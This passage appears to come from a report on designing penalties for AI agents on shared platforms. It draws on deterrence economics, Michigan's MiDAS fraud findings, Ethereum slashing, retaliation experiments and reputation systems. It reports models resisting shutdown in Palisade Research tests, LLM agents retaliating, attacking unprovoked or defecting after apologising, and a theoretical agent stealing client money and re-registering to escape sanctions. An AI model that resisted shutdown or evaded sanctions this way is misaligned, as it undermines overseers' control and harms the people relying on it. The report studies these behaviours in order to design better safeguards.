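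For a risk-neutral agent, lowering *q* by one percentage point therefore strengthens deterrence as much as raising *p* by one point. But among the 1,000 posts in the first example, lowering *q* by one point spares about ten honest posts, while raising *p* by one point catches only 0.2 more deceptive posts on average.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, mention an exception that they attribute to Henrik Lando. A court can blame a person for someone else's crime whether or not he commits crimes of his own, so this risk doesn't weaken his reason to comply. A platform that attributes one agent's posts to another would make this kind of mistake. The resulting penalty is as unfair as other wrongful penalties, but it doesn't reduce deterrence in the same way.

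Rizzolli and Stanca tested the effect of errors on Italian students. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from someone else. The fine for theft was also €10, but a thief kept the stolen money. In the first experiment, with 48 students, the shares who chose to steal were:

| Thieves who escape the fine | Honest students who pay it | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 81% |
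| 0% | 50% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |

In a second experiment, 144 other students each made only one decision, and the difference between the two kinds of error was larger. When half of the thieves escaped, 75% of students stole, compared with 92% when half of the honest students were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the difference to risk aversion. A wrongful fine took an honest student's last €10, whereas a thief who escaped a fine had €20 instead of €10. When the researchers adjusted the starting amounts so that the same sums were at stake, the difference disappeared, which suggests that the students did not have a separate aversion to unjust fines. An agent that maximises its expected reward should respond equally to both errors.

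The large jump from 29% is partly due to the size of the fine. Because the fine equalled the gain, theft broke even when there were no errors, and each of the error rates in the table gave theft an average advantage of €5. A fine of €20 would have removed this advantage. The experiment shows that people respond to both kinds of error, but not that errors would stop a fine set well above the gain from deterring theft.

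Heavier sanctions can therefore restore deterrence, but they also make each wrongful penalty worse. Deterrence matters less if violators do not respond to incentives, as Guerra and Nilssen (2022) assume in *Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors*. In their model, criminals commit a crime in every period they are free, so prison prevents crime only by confining them. Johnson calls this containment, and the model describes an agent with a persistent bug better than Becker's does.

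Guerra and Nilssen weigh the harm from crimes against the harm of keeping innocent people in prison. Suppose 5% of agents violate a norm whenever a platform admits them. Each round, the platform investigates 20% of the admitted agents, excludes 95% of the violators among them, and wrongly excludes 5% of the others. A violation does three times as much harm as excluding a compliant agent for one round. Their formula then gives a best exclusion length of about four rounds. If the platform wrongly excludes 10% of the compliant agents it investigates, the best length falls to about one round. If it instead excludes only half of the violators it investigates, the best length is about three rounds.

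In Guerra and Nilssen's model, more errors, whether false positives or missed violations, call for shorter exclusions. But when violations are very harmful relative to wrongful exclusions, more errors call for longer ones. Permanent exclusion does badly because false positives accumulate until the platform has excluded almost everyone. The model leaves out the agent's record, so the result concerns the length of a flat sanction.

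### Experiments on punishment under doubt

People often punish when they are unsure who deserves it. In Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni's *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, participants in a public goods game could punish each other but had only unreliable information about who had contributed. They punished anyway, and the option to punish no longer reliably helped the group.

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied both how accurately participants could see each other's contributions and how severe punishment could be. When participants could see contributions exactly, more severe punishment led to higher average payoffs. When their information was imperfect, the relationship was U-shaped. Punishment of ordinary severity left groups worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment brought payoffs back to about the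 level without punishment, because the gains from more cooperation offset its cost.

This result is a problem for graduated schemes because a moderate penalty can be too weak to change behaviour and still impose losses on everyone, including those punished by mistake. A warning that imposes no losses avoids this problem, but intermediate penalties may not. In the experiment, people punish each other at their own expense, and some may retaliate after a wrongful punishment. A fine that a platform collects automatically wastes less than this kind of punishment.

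Outsiders may judge more carefully than group members. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* reports an experiment in which third parties decided whether to punish people who might have taken something from someone else. They punished more readily when the evidence was better, but neither the size of the sanction nor the amount of harm affected their decisions. This differs from Becker's observation that juries hesitate when penalties are very high. If people don't become more careful as the stakes rise, the designer of a scheme has to explicitly require stronger evidence for heavier sanctions.

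*Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) reports that groups cooperated more and earned more when a majority had to approve each punishment, even with imperfect information. This was mainly because majorities blocked punishments aimed at people who had contributed. When people can choose between institutions, such protection against wrongful punishment also affects whether they hand their sanctioning power to a central authority, according to *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016).

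In principle, a vote can also correct detection errors. Suppose three independent judges each have the accuracy of the detector in the first example, and the platform penalises a post only if at least two of them flag it. The platform would penalise about 20 deceptive posts and 7 honest ones, so the share of wrongful penalties would fall from 72% to 26%. But three copies of the same language model with the same instructions are not independent, and if they make identical mistakes, the vote gives the same result as a single judge.

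### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the program worked, based on the plaintiffs' complaint.

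The program looked for discrepancies between benefit claims and employers' wage records. It spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, the program would assign them about $460 in every week. Their truthful statement that they had earned nothing since losing the job would then look false.

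The program then sent a questionnaire with questions such as whether the person had intentionally provided false information. The questionnaire did not explain the suspicion and often went to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) also describes this default. Such a default would be less of a problem for a software agent that checks its messages constantly, but an agent without a memory could not explain what it had done in an earlier session.

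The agency later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it at the time, and the agency's director, Julia Dale, still cited it in a letter (Dale, 2023). Both figures give the share of fraud findings that were wrong, which corresponds to the 72% in the first example. They don't measure how often the program accused honest claimants, which corresponds to the 5%. If 0.9% of posts were deceptive, 85% of the penalties from the detector in the first example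 would also be wrongful.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The program often identified overpayments correctly but treated accidental ones as deliberate, like the strict authority in Rubinstein's one-round game.

Wage averaging was a different kind of error. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on cases that had also involved staff, attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals to this practice. A rule that penalised people only at the third flag would have done little to protect them, because the formula would misjudge the same person in every quarter of partial employment.

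Investigators made fewer wrongful findings than the computer alone, but still many. Human review may not account for the whole difference, since the cases that the program referred to investigators may have been stronger from the start. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, probably in part because many people didn't learn of the accusation until after the deadline to appeal.

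The agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of wrongly obtaining $2,500 was billed $12,500. According to the complaint, the demands were regularly between $10,000 and $50,000. Michigan Public reported that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. In Becker's formula, a fine has almost no social cost because someone else receives the money. In Michigan, the state both imposed the fines and received the money, which gave it a financial reason to overlook wrongful fines. A platform that keeps the fines it collects would have the same conflict of interest.

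The penalty schedule did not prevent any of this. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) tightened the rules for proving fraud but left the multiples high. The penalty was twice the amount for a first fraud below $500 and four times the amount for a repeat or any larger fraud. The schedule was both proportional and graduated, but it started high, and someone who had done nothing wrong still had to pay.

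The legislature later lowered the multiples. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) now sets the penalty at the amount obtained for a first violation and one and a half times that amount for a repeat. The accused person in the example would owe a penalty of $2,500 instead of $10,000, in addition to repayment. The higher rate applies only if the repeat occurs after the agency has sent proper notice of the first violation. The notice requirement matters for automated systems because they can find several old violations at once. MiDAS searched the previous six years of claims, so it could have produced a long record before the person heard of the first accusation.

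The act also forbids a finding based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide whether the violation was intentional. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the seizures, but a court ruling had excluded people from whom the state first collected money before March 2015.

### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum penalises software on much firmer evidence. It is a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. Programs called validators propose and approve new entries, and the operator of each one deposits at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, as security. If a validator signs two contradictory messages, anyone who has both can prove the violation, which rules out the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed. But the signatures do not prove intent, because an operator who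 runs a backup copy of a validator may sign twice by accident.

The penalty is called slashing. Its current form dates from the Pectra upgrade, which went live on 7 May 2025, according to Modali and Natale (2025), in *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*. The specification, Ethereum's *Electra*, divides it into two parts. The validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance and has to leave the network. About 18 days later, it loses a further amount that depends on how many others were at fault:

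penalty = *B* × min(3*S*/*T*, 1).

*B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the combined balance of all validators slashed within about 18 days before or after that validator's own violation, and *T* is the total balance of all active validators. These are what the specification calls effective balances, which are rounded and capped.

Suppose a million validators have 32 ETH each. Leaving aside small losses from missed duties, each slashed validator then loses:

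| Validators slashed together | Immediate penalty (ETH) | Later penalty (ETH) | Total (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 9.6 | 9.61 |
| One third or more | 0.008 | The rest | 32 |

Before Pectra, the immediate penalty alone was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH, as eth2book's *Part 2* explains. Ethereum had raised it twice, from 1/128 to 1/64 and then to 1/32. Pectra also allowed a single validator to hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a validator with that balance would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake, but it now loses 0.5 ETH initially. Kiln, which runs validators, describes the new rules as more permissive towards operator errors that do not threaten the network.

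The penalty rises with the number of violators, which serves as a measure of both harm and intent. A single validator that signs twice does almost no damage and probably signed the second time by accident. If validators with a third of the total balance do it together, they can make the network approve two conflicting histories, and they lose their entire balance. A validator's record does not affect the penalty, because a slashed validator has to leave after its first violation.

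This formula treats a shared software bug the same as a coordinated attack. If a faulty update made 100,000 validators sign twice, each would lose 9.6 ETH although none of their operators intended harm. Operators can lower this risk by choosing software that few others use. If most AI agents run on a handful of language models, the firms behind them have less choice, and a similar penalty would often punish them for a mistake in someone else's model.

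The formula also depends on conclusive evidence. A sudden wave of violations is a reason for alarm about the violators if signatures prove each violation, but if a program infers violations from incomplete data, the wave may mean that the program is wrong. Had Michigan applied Ethereum's formula to its fraud findings, the penalties would have risen with each person wrongly accused because of wage averaging.

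## Retaliation and escalating punishment

Agents that enforce norms among themselves can retaliate against a fine with one of their own, unlike the people Michigan fined or the validators Ethereum slashes. In peer punishment, one agent sanctions another, usually at some loss to itself, and the punished agent may punish it back. If each punishment draws another, a single mistake can start a long and damaging exchange.

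### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it returns exactly one defection for each defection. Suppose each agent gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 a software fault makes A defect.

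In round 4, B copies A's defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5, A copies B's defection, while B copies A's cooperation. They take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. The punishment continues indefinitely but stays at the same level, since neither returns more than it received.

A second mistake changes the pattern. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperating. If the other agent defects by mistake, both defect in every later round. When mistakes keep occurring at random, even rarely, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with only one defecting. Each averages a payoff of 2.25 per round, the same as agents that choose by coin toss.

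### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat still cooperates with probability *f* after its partner defects. A high *f* ends cycles of retaliation quickly but makes defection profitable.

An agent that defects once against such a partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. If it then cooperates, the partner's retaliation costs it 3, with probability 1 − *f*. The single defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *f*) is at least 2, so *f* can be at most one third. An agent that defects in every round averages 5*f* + (1 − *f*), which stays below 3 if *f* is below one half. Per Molander, and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, derived the general limit, which is the smaller of the two values:

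*f* ≤ min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

*T* is the payoff of a lone defector (5 in the example), *R* that of mutual cooperation (3), *P* that of mutual defection (1) and *S* that of a lone cooperator (0). At the limit of one third, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents forgives. The payoffs of Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse robots give the same limit. The formula assumes that the next round counts as much as the current one. If an agent gives the next round 0.9 times the weight of the current one, the limit falls to about 26%, because future retaliation matters less to it.

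Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't rely on chance. An agent that has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it:

| Round | Tit-for-tat: A | Tit-for-tat: B | Contrite: A | Contrite: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
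| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The contrite pair loses 2 points in total from the mistake, compared with an average of 3 for a generous pair. But contrition works only if both agents agree on what happened. Suppose A cooperates in round 3 and B's log wrongly records a defection. B retaliates, A treats this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, and B treats A's reply as a new offence. They then alternate retaliations, as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. A platform can prevent this by keeping one log that both agents use. Agents playing generous tit-for-tat don't need to agree on what happened, because they forgive regardless of who was at fault.

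### When equal return escalates

Tit-for-tat has only two moves, so its punishments cannot grow. If agents can choose the size of a punishment, even a rule of returning equal punishment leads to escalation when each side perceives the punishments it receives as harsher than those it gives.

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) demonstrated escalation in six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The experimenters told each person to apply the same force they had just received, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate, it would reach 3.3 newtons after eight turns, 13 times the original force. The measured increase over eight turns was 3.2 newtons.

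In a second test, 12 people tried to reproduce a force on their own finger. They pressed too hard when they used the other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they moved a joystick that controlled the machine. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and weakens the sensation, so a self-generated force feels about half as strong.

Software agents have no such reflex, but an agent that measures harm by its own loss can make a larger error. In many punishment experiments, a punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from someone else. If two agents measure every punishment by how much it lowers their own reward, each counts a punishment it receives as 3 and one it gives as 1. An agent that has lost 3 tokens then spends 3 to retaliate equally, which takes 9 from its opponent. The opponent spends 9 to take 27. The punishment triples with every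 turn, although both agents intend to return only as much harm as they received.

The error can also be subtler, as when an agent on a shared server knows that a delay cost it a sale but not how much its own bursts of requests harmed others. The best remedy is a common measure of harm, such as the victim's loss as the platform calculates it. Without one, agents can limit escalation by returning only part of the harm they think they received. With the 38% error from the finger experiment, retaliation shrinks if each side returns less than 72% of the harm it perceives. With the token error, each side would have to return less than a third.

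### Counter-punishment and feuds in the laboratory

Most experiments on human peer punishment give the punished person no chance to retaliate. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a meta-analysis of 187 effects of rewards and punishments, found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80). Rewards had a similar effect. In experiments with a widely used public goods design, the effect of punishment was 1.02 standard deviations when groups stayed together and 0.37 when the experimenter reshuffled them every round.

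Harsher punishment did not clearly work better. The effect on cooperation was between 0.76 and 0.90 whether a token spent on punishment removed one, two, three or four tokens from the target. But these figures come from different experiments, and few used a ratio other than one to three. Balliet and colleagues also caution that a punishment can raise cooperation and still cost more than the added cooperation is worth.

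Punishment costs more when people can retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which people could punish those who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

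An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that members of fixed groups retaliated against 30% of 91 punishments. Of these replies, 44% were as heavy as the original punishment and 41% were heavier. Among people who met new partners every round, only 13% of replies were heavier. Average contributions in fixed groups were 8.4 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.5 without punishment and 14.8 in a control session where nobody could retaliate. Each exchange allowed only one reply, so retaliation could not spiral, but the threat of that reply still discouraged many punishers.

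In Nikiforakis and Engelmann's *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (2011), participants could keep punishing each other for as long as they wanted, within broad limits. Most avoided feuds by punishing less in the first place. When feuds could continue across rounds, cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those of groups where nobody could take revenge.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, then followed 30 groups of four students for 30 rounds:

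| | No punishment | Punishment without revenge | Punishment with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Punishment points per person per round, rounds 1–15 | None | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Punishment points per person per round, rounds 16–30 | None | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings per person per round, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

Unlike in the shorter experiments, contributions stayed high even when revenge was possible, but punishment did not fade as it did where revenge was impossible. Each punishment point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the extra half point per round accounts for about 2 of the 3.4-token difference in earnings in the last row. With ten groups of each kind, this earnings difference is not statistically significant. Much of the continued punishment came from two feuding groups, so a typical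 group may never feud while a few lose heavily.

People sometimes take revenge on others who did nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston, people spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens if the gap was larger. They punished roughly in proportion to the violation, although no rule required it. In several other cities, people punished those who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders.

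In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, participants did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was a high contributor. Across all cities, people who had received more punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. The link was clear in only seven of the cities when each was analysed separately, so revenge is probably not the whole explanation. Where this antisocial punishment was common, punishing free riders raised their contributions less. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative.

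### Retaliation between language-model agents

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test of how language-model agents respond to a staged betrayal. Two agents each chose a number, and a higher number from one lowered the other's profit. When the experimenters raised the opponent's number to 5.625 in round 6, the agent raised its own to 5. When they lowered the opponent's number to 2.5 in round 7, the agent went back to 3.75.

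The paper interprets this as tit-for-tat followed by forgiveness, but most of the apparent retaliation is what an agent with no interest in punishing would have done. By the paper's profit formula, the most profitable reply to 5.625 is about 4.7, and going up to 5 costs the agent only about 0.1 in profit. The reply was also smaller than the provocation, so an exchange of this kind would die out.

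Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies or better, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy. But *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier studies in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as well as for people.

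Language models can also write a retaliation rule in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), they wrote strategies that programs then played for 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped to its opposite. At least one of the two players' moves is then flipped in 19% of rounds, so a strategy needs some forgiveness to keep cooperation going.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies and compensation help. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended and let each apologise before choosing its next move. In one version, an apologising agent could also take over part of its opponent's penalty. For example, if a one-sided defection led to penalties of 0 and 10, a transfer of 5 would leave both agents with 5.

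After one-sided defections, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved to mutual cooperation when an apology came with compensation, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 did not. Mistral also apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. A verbal apology is therefore poor evidence that a feud is over. Each test ended after the next move, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation would have lasted.

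Continued defection after an apology may also be reasonable. In the harshest version of the game, each player receives a penalty of 5 if both cooperate and 8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the victim receives 10. A lone defection lowers the defector's penalty by 5 and one retaliation raises it by 5, so the limit on safe forgiveness is zero. In the two milder versions, the limit is between two thirds and three quarters.

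In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a public goods game with open Qwen 2.5 models and did not find the human pattern of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received and the punishment it then gave was between −0.13 and 0.12, so agents hardly retaliated. Some models still punished high contributors, and a rule against revenge would not have stopped this antisocial punishment. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may behave differently.

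Agents may also attack without being provoked. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) let agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack, so it couldn't show retaliation. But every observed game with a finite number of periods ended in an attack, which suggests that a known end date is a risk for groups of agents that can harm one another.

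### Ways to stop a spiral

A ceiling on the size of each punishment does not limit the number of punishments. With a ceiling of 3 newtons, the force in the finger experiment would stop growing at the eighth turn, but both people would keep pressing at 3 newtons. A ceiling on the total punishment in an incident would also end the exchange. But under either ceiling, an agent with enough to gain can violate the norm and accept the maximum punishment.

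A platform can instead forbid agents to punish those who punish them. In the 30-round experiment, earnings were highest where revenge was impossible. But a ban also protects people who punish cooperators. Putterman and co-authors found that allowing people to punish punishers increased cooperation and earnings when everyone could see the full history of punishments and anyone could punish anyone else. Communication may reduce the need for a ban. In experiments by Andrighetto and co-authors, where participants kept the same identifiers throughout, groups that could communicate contributed and earned more whether or not counter-punishment was possible.

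Another solution is to let only a central enforcer punish, since agents can't fine the platform back. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the cost of feuds may explain why human groups often delegate punishment to a few members, such as the police. In the meta-analysis, central punishment raised cooperation by 0.55 standard deviations and peer punishment by 0.78, but the difference disappeared once Balliet and colleagues accounted for whether punishing was costly. They think costly punishment works better because it shows that the punisher cares about the group. That signal would not matter to an agent that only maximises its reward. But one faulty rule in a central enforcer affects everyone, as in Michigan, and the group has to pay for the enforcer and monitor it.

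Letting old offences expire does not by itself end feuds. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, yet its feuds never end, because each retaliation is a fresh offence. Expiry works only if the grievance lapses before the agent can retaliate. In the version of the 30-round experiment without revenge, participants received new identification numbers every round, so they could not carry a grudge into the next one. This has a serious drawback for a graduated scheme, because the platform must still recognise repeat offenders even if other agents can't.

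Restitution makes the violator compensate the victim instead of simply harming the violator. When a peer punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from a violator, all 4 are destroyed, while a transfer of 3 tokens to the victim destroys none and leaves the victim with less reason to retaliate. But restitution alone, like confiscation without a fine, deters violations only if detection is nearly certain. Paying victims also gives agents a reason to report violations that never happened.

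### Announced escalation and mutual escalation

Feuds and graduated sanctions both escalate, but graduated sanctions follow a schedule announced in advance, and the violator can stop the escalation by complying. In a feud, each punishment triggers the next, so an agent that wants to stop has to accept the last punishment without retaliating.

This distinction no longer holds if agents apply graduated schedules to each other without a shared record. Suppose A and B both use a fine that starts at 5 and doubles with each repetition, and both treat an undeserved fine as a violation. A exceeds a request limit because of a fault that its log does not record. B fines it 5. A records this as B's first violation and fines B 5. B records a second violation by A and fines it 10, and A fines B 10. After eight fines, the two agents have paid 150 in total, and the next fine is 80. With a flat fine of 5,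 they would have paid 40.

Graduated fines therefore make a feud more expensive when the agents themselves impose them. To prevent this, the rules must state that a fine imposed under them is not itself a violation. An agent that considers a fine unjust also needs a way to contest it other than fining the agent that imposed it.

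## Keeping a record of agents that can be copied or replaced

A fine that doubles with each offence works only if the platform can identify agents it has fined before. A proportional fine doesn't need this record, because at 1 per tonne, a fishing agent that exceeds its limit by 40 tonnes owes 40 under any account name. Software can return under a new account within seconds to avoid a higher fine, so the price of a new account limits how far graduated fines can rise.

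Suppose the penalties for successive violations are 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 8 for every later one, and a new account costs 3. The platform detects every violation and collects each penalty at once. After two violations, a third under the same account would cost 4. A new account plus its first penalty also costs 4, but the violation after that costs 2 instead of 8. An agent that keeps violating therefore does best to replace its account after every second violation:

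| Violations per account | Cost of account and penalties | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| No replacement | Penalties only | Rises towards 8 |

Such an agent never pays the penalties of 4 and 8, and if each violation earns it 3.5, it can keep violating indefinitely. It does even better if it can escape a penalty, such as a suspension or an unpaid bill, by abandoning the account. It then pays 1 and 2, and avoids the penalty of 4 by buying a new account for 3, so three violations cost it 6. A proportional fine also fails in this case if it exceeds the price of a new account.

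If the platform collects every penalty, a new account would have to cost at least 17 to keep this agent on its old one. Compared with the full penalty of 8, a clean record saves the agent 7 on the first violation, 6 on the second and 4 on the third, for a total of 17. Milder early penalties make a clean record more valuable, so the platform has to charge more for a new account. With a flat penalty of 8, a clean record saves nothing, so agents that can't avoid paying the penalty gain nothing by changing accounts.

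An agent that switches to a new account loses the value of its old one. An established seller may lose years of good reviews, while an agent that arrived yesterday loses only its registration fee.

### What honest newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a group can sustain when its members can take new names at will. Their players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In every round some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

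If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and no player gains overall by defecting. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and receive the trust that newcomers get. The group can prevent this by having newcomers cooperate with veterans who sometimes defect against them.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, veterans must then exploit newcomers in about 58% of rounds. A newcomer loses about 1.05 in dues on arrival and recovers half of that, on average, by exploiting later newcomers, for a net loss of about 0.53 out of a possible 10. The loss is this small because the dues only have to outweigh the gain from a single defection, which is 1. Honest players who leave early lose more because they have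 little time to recover their dues.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always distrusting newcomers. Distrusting them only after a round in which someone misbehaved would help little, because in a large group someone makes a mistake in almost every round. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they gain nothing by defecting and starting again. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. A probation in which newcomers handle only small tasks wastes more, because nobody receives what they give up.

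This result undermines the main reason for low first penalties, which was to forgive honest mistakes by agents with clean records, because every new account has a clean record. A platform can treat new accounts as strictly as repeat offenders until they have complied for a while, or it can charge for entry, but both measures burden honest newcomers. Making reputation resistant to manipulation is still an open aim for scientific networks where an identity is just a cryptographic key. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats distrust of newcomers in these networks as an inherent social cost.

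### Fees, deposits and verified names

An entry fee replaces the dues but keeps some honest agents out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With the payoffs above, a fee would have to exceed 100 to stop a rich player from defecting and starting again, but a poor player expects to earn at most 10 from taking part.

A deposit is cheaper for honest agents because they get it back. It needs an authority to decide who forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback on the internet, but a platform that imposes sanctions already plays this role. The deposit also stops agents from leaving without paying, as it does for Ethereum's validators. But it doesn't by itself protect a graduated schedule. If an agent can pay its first penalty of 1, withdraw the rest and open a new account with the same money, every violation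 costs 1. The platform has to hold the deposit until the old violations expire, so that a new account requires a second deposit.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose good record attracts business, and which can steal the money clients entrust to it and restart under a new name. Suppose the agent can either steal 70% of that money or earn a 6% fee on it in every period, and gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before. When records change slowly, each extra dollar entrusted to the agent adds 70 cents to what it can steal but only 60 cents to the value of its present and future fees, so a better record makes theft more tempting.

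A forfeitable deposit of 0.2 for each 1 of business lowers the gain from theft to 0.5, but it also makes honest work less profitable. If tying up the money costs 1% per period, the value of the fees falls from 0.6 to 0.58. In Gatta and colleagues' numerical solutions of the model, theft is generally profitable in fewer situations if the agent must restart from nothing than if it keeps its old account with a lower score. For an agent with a valuable record, losing its name is itself a heavy penalty. These results are theoretical and have not been tested on real agents.

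Verified names avoid both fees and dues. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community. The intermediary checks each person's identity but signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, so it can't link the pseudonym to the person. Members then distrust anyone without such a pseudonym. Someone still has to decide how large a community is. One name for all online auctions makes a bad record harder to escape than one name per auction site, but connects activities that people may want to keep separate.

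A limit of one name per person doesn't carry over directly to software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that AI agents have no body to verify and that copying their abilities costs almost nothing. The platform therefore has to decide what should receive the single name.

### Copies, updates and the unit that carries the record

A record could belong to a running instance, a model version, or the firm that operates the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the right unit depends on whose goals a sanction would frustrate. Its example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts deters nobody. If each is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both.

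Some models may resemble the second pair. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Excluding one of its many instances might therefore matter little to such a model.

Copies also make violations hard to count. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies of an agent, and a shared fault makes each copy exceed a request limit once. Under the schedule of 1, 2, 4 and 8, separate records result in 100 first penalties, for a total of 100. A single record for the firm results in a total of 783 for one fault. But with separate records, a firm that deliberately exceeds the limit 100 times can also keep its total penalty to 100 by spreading the violations over 100 copies.

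A platform can avoid both errors by counting incidents. It could treat identical failures as one violation until it has notified the firm, and count any later ones separately. It can still set the fine in proportion to the harm that all 100 copies caused, which removes the incentive to disguise a deliberate burst of violations as a fault.

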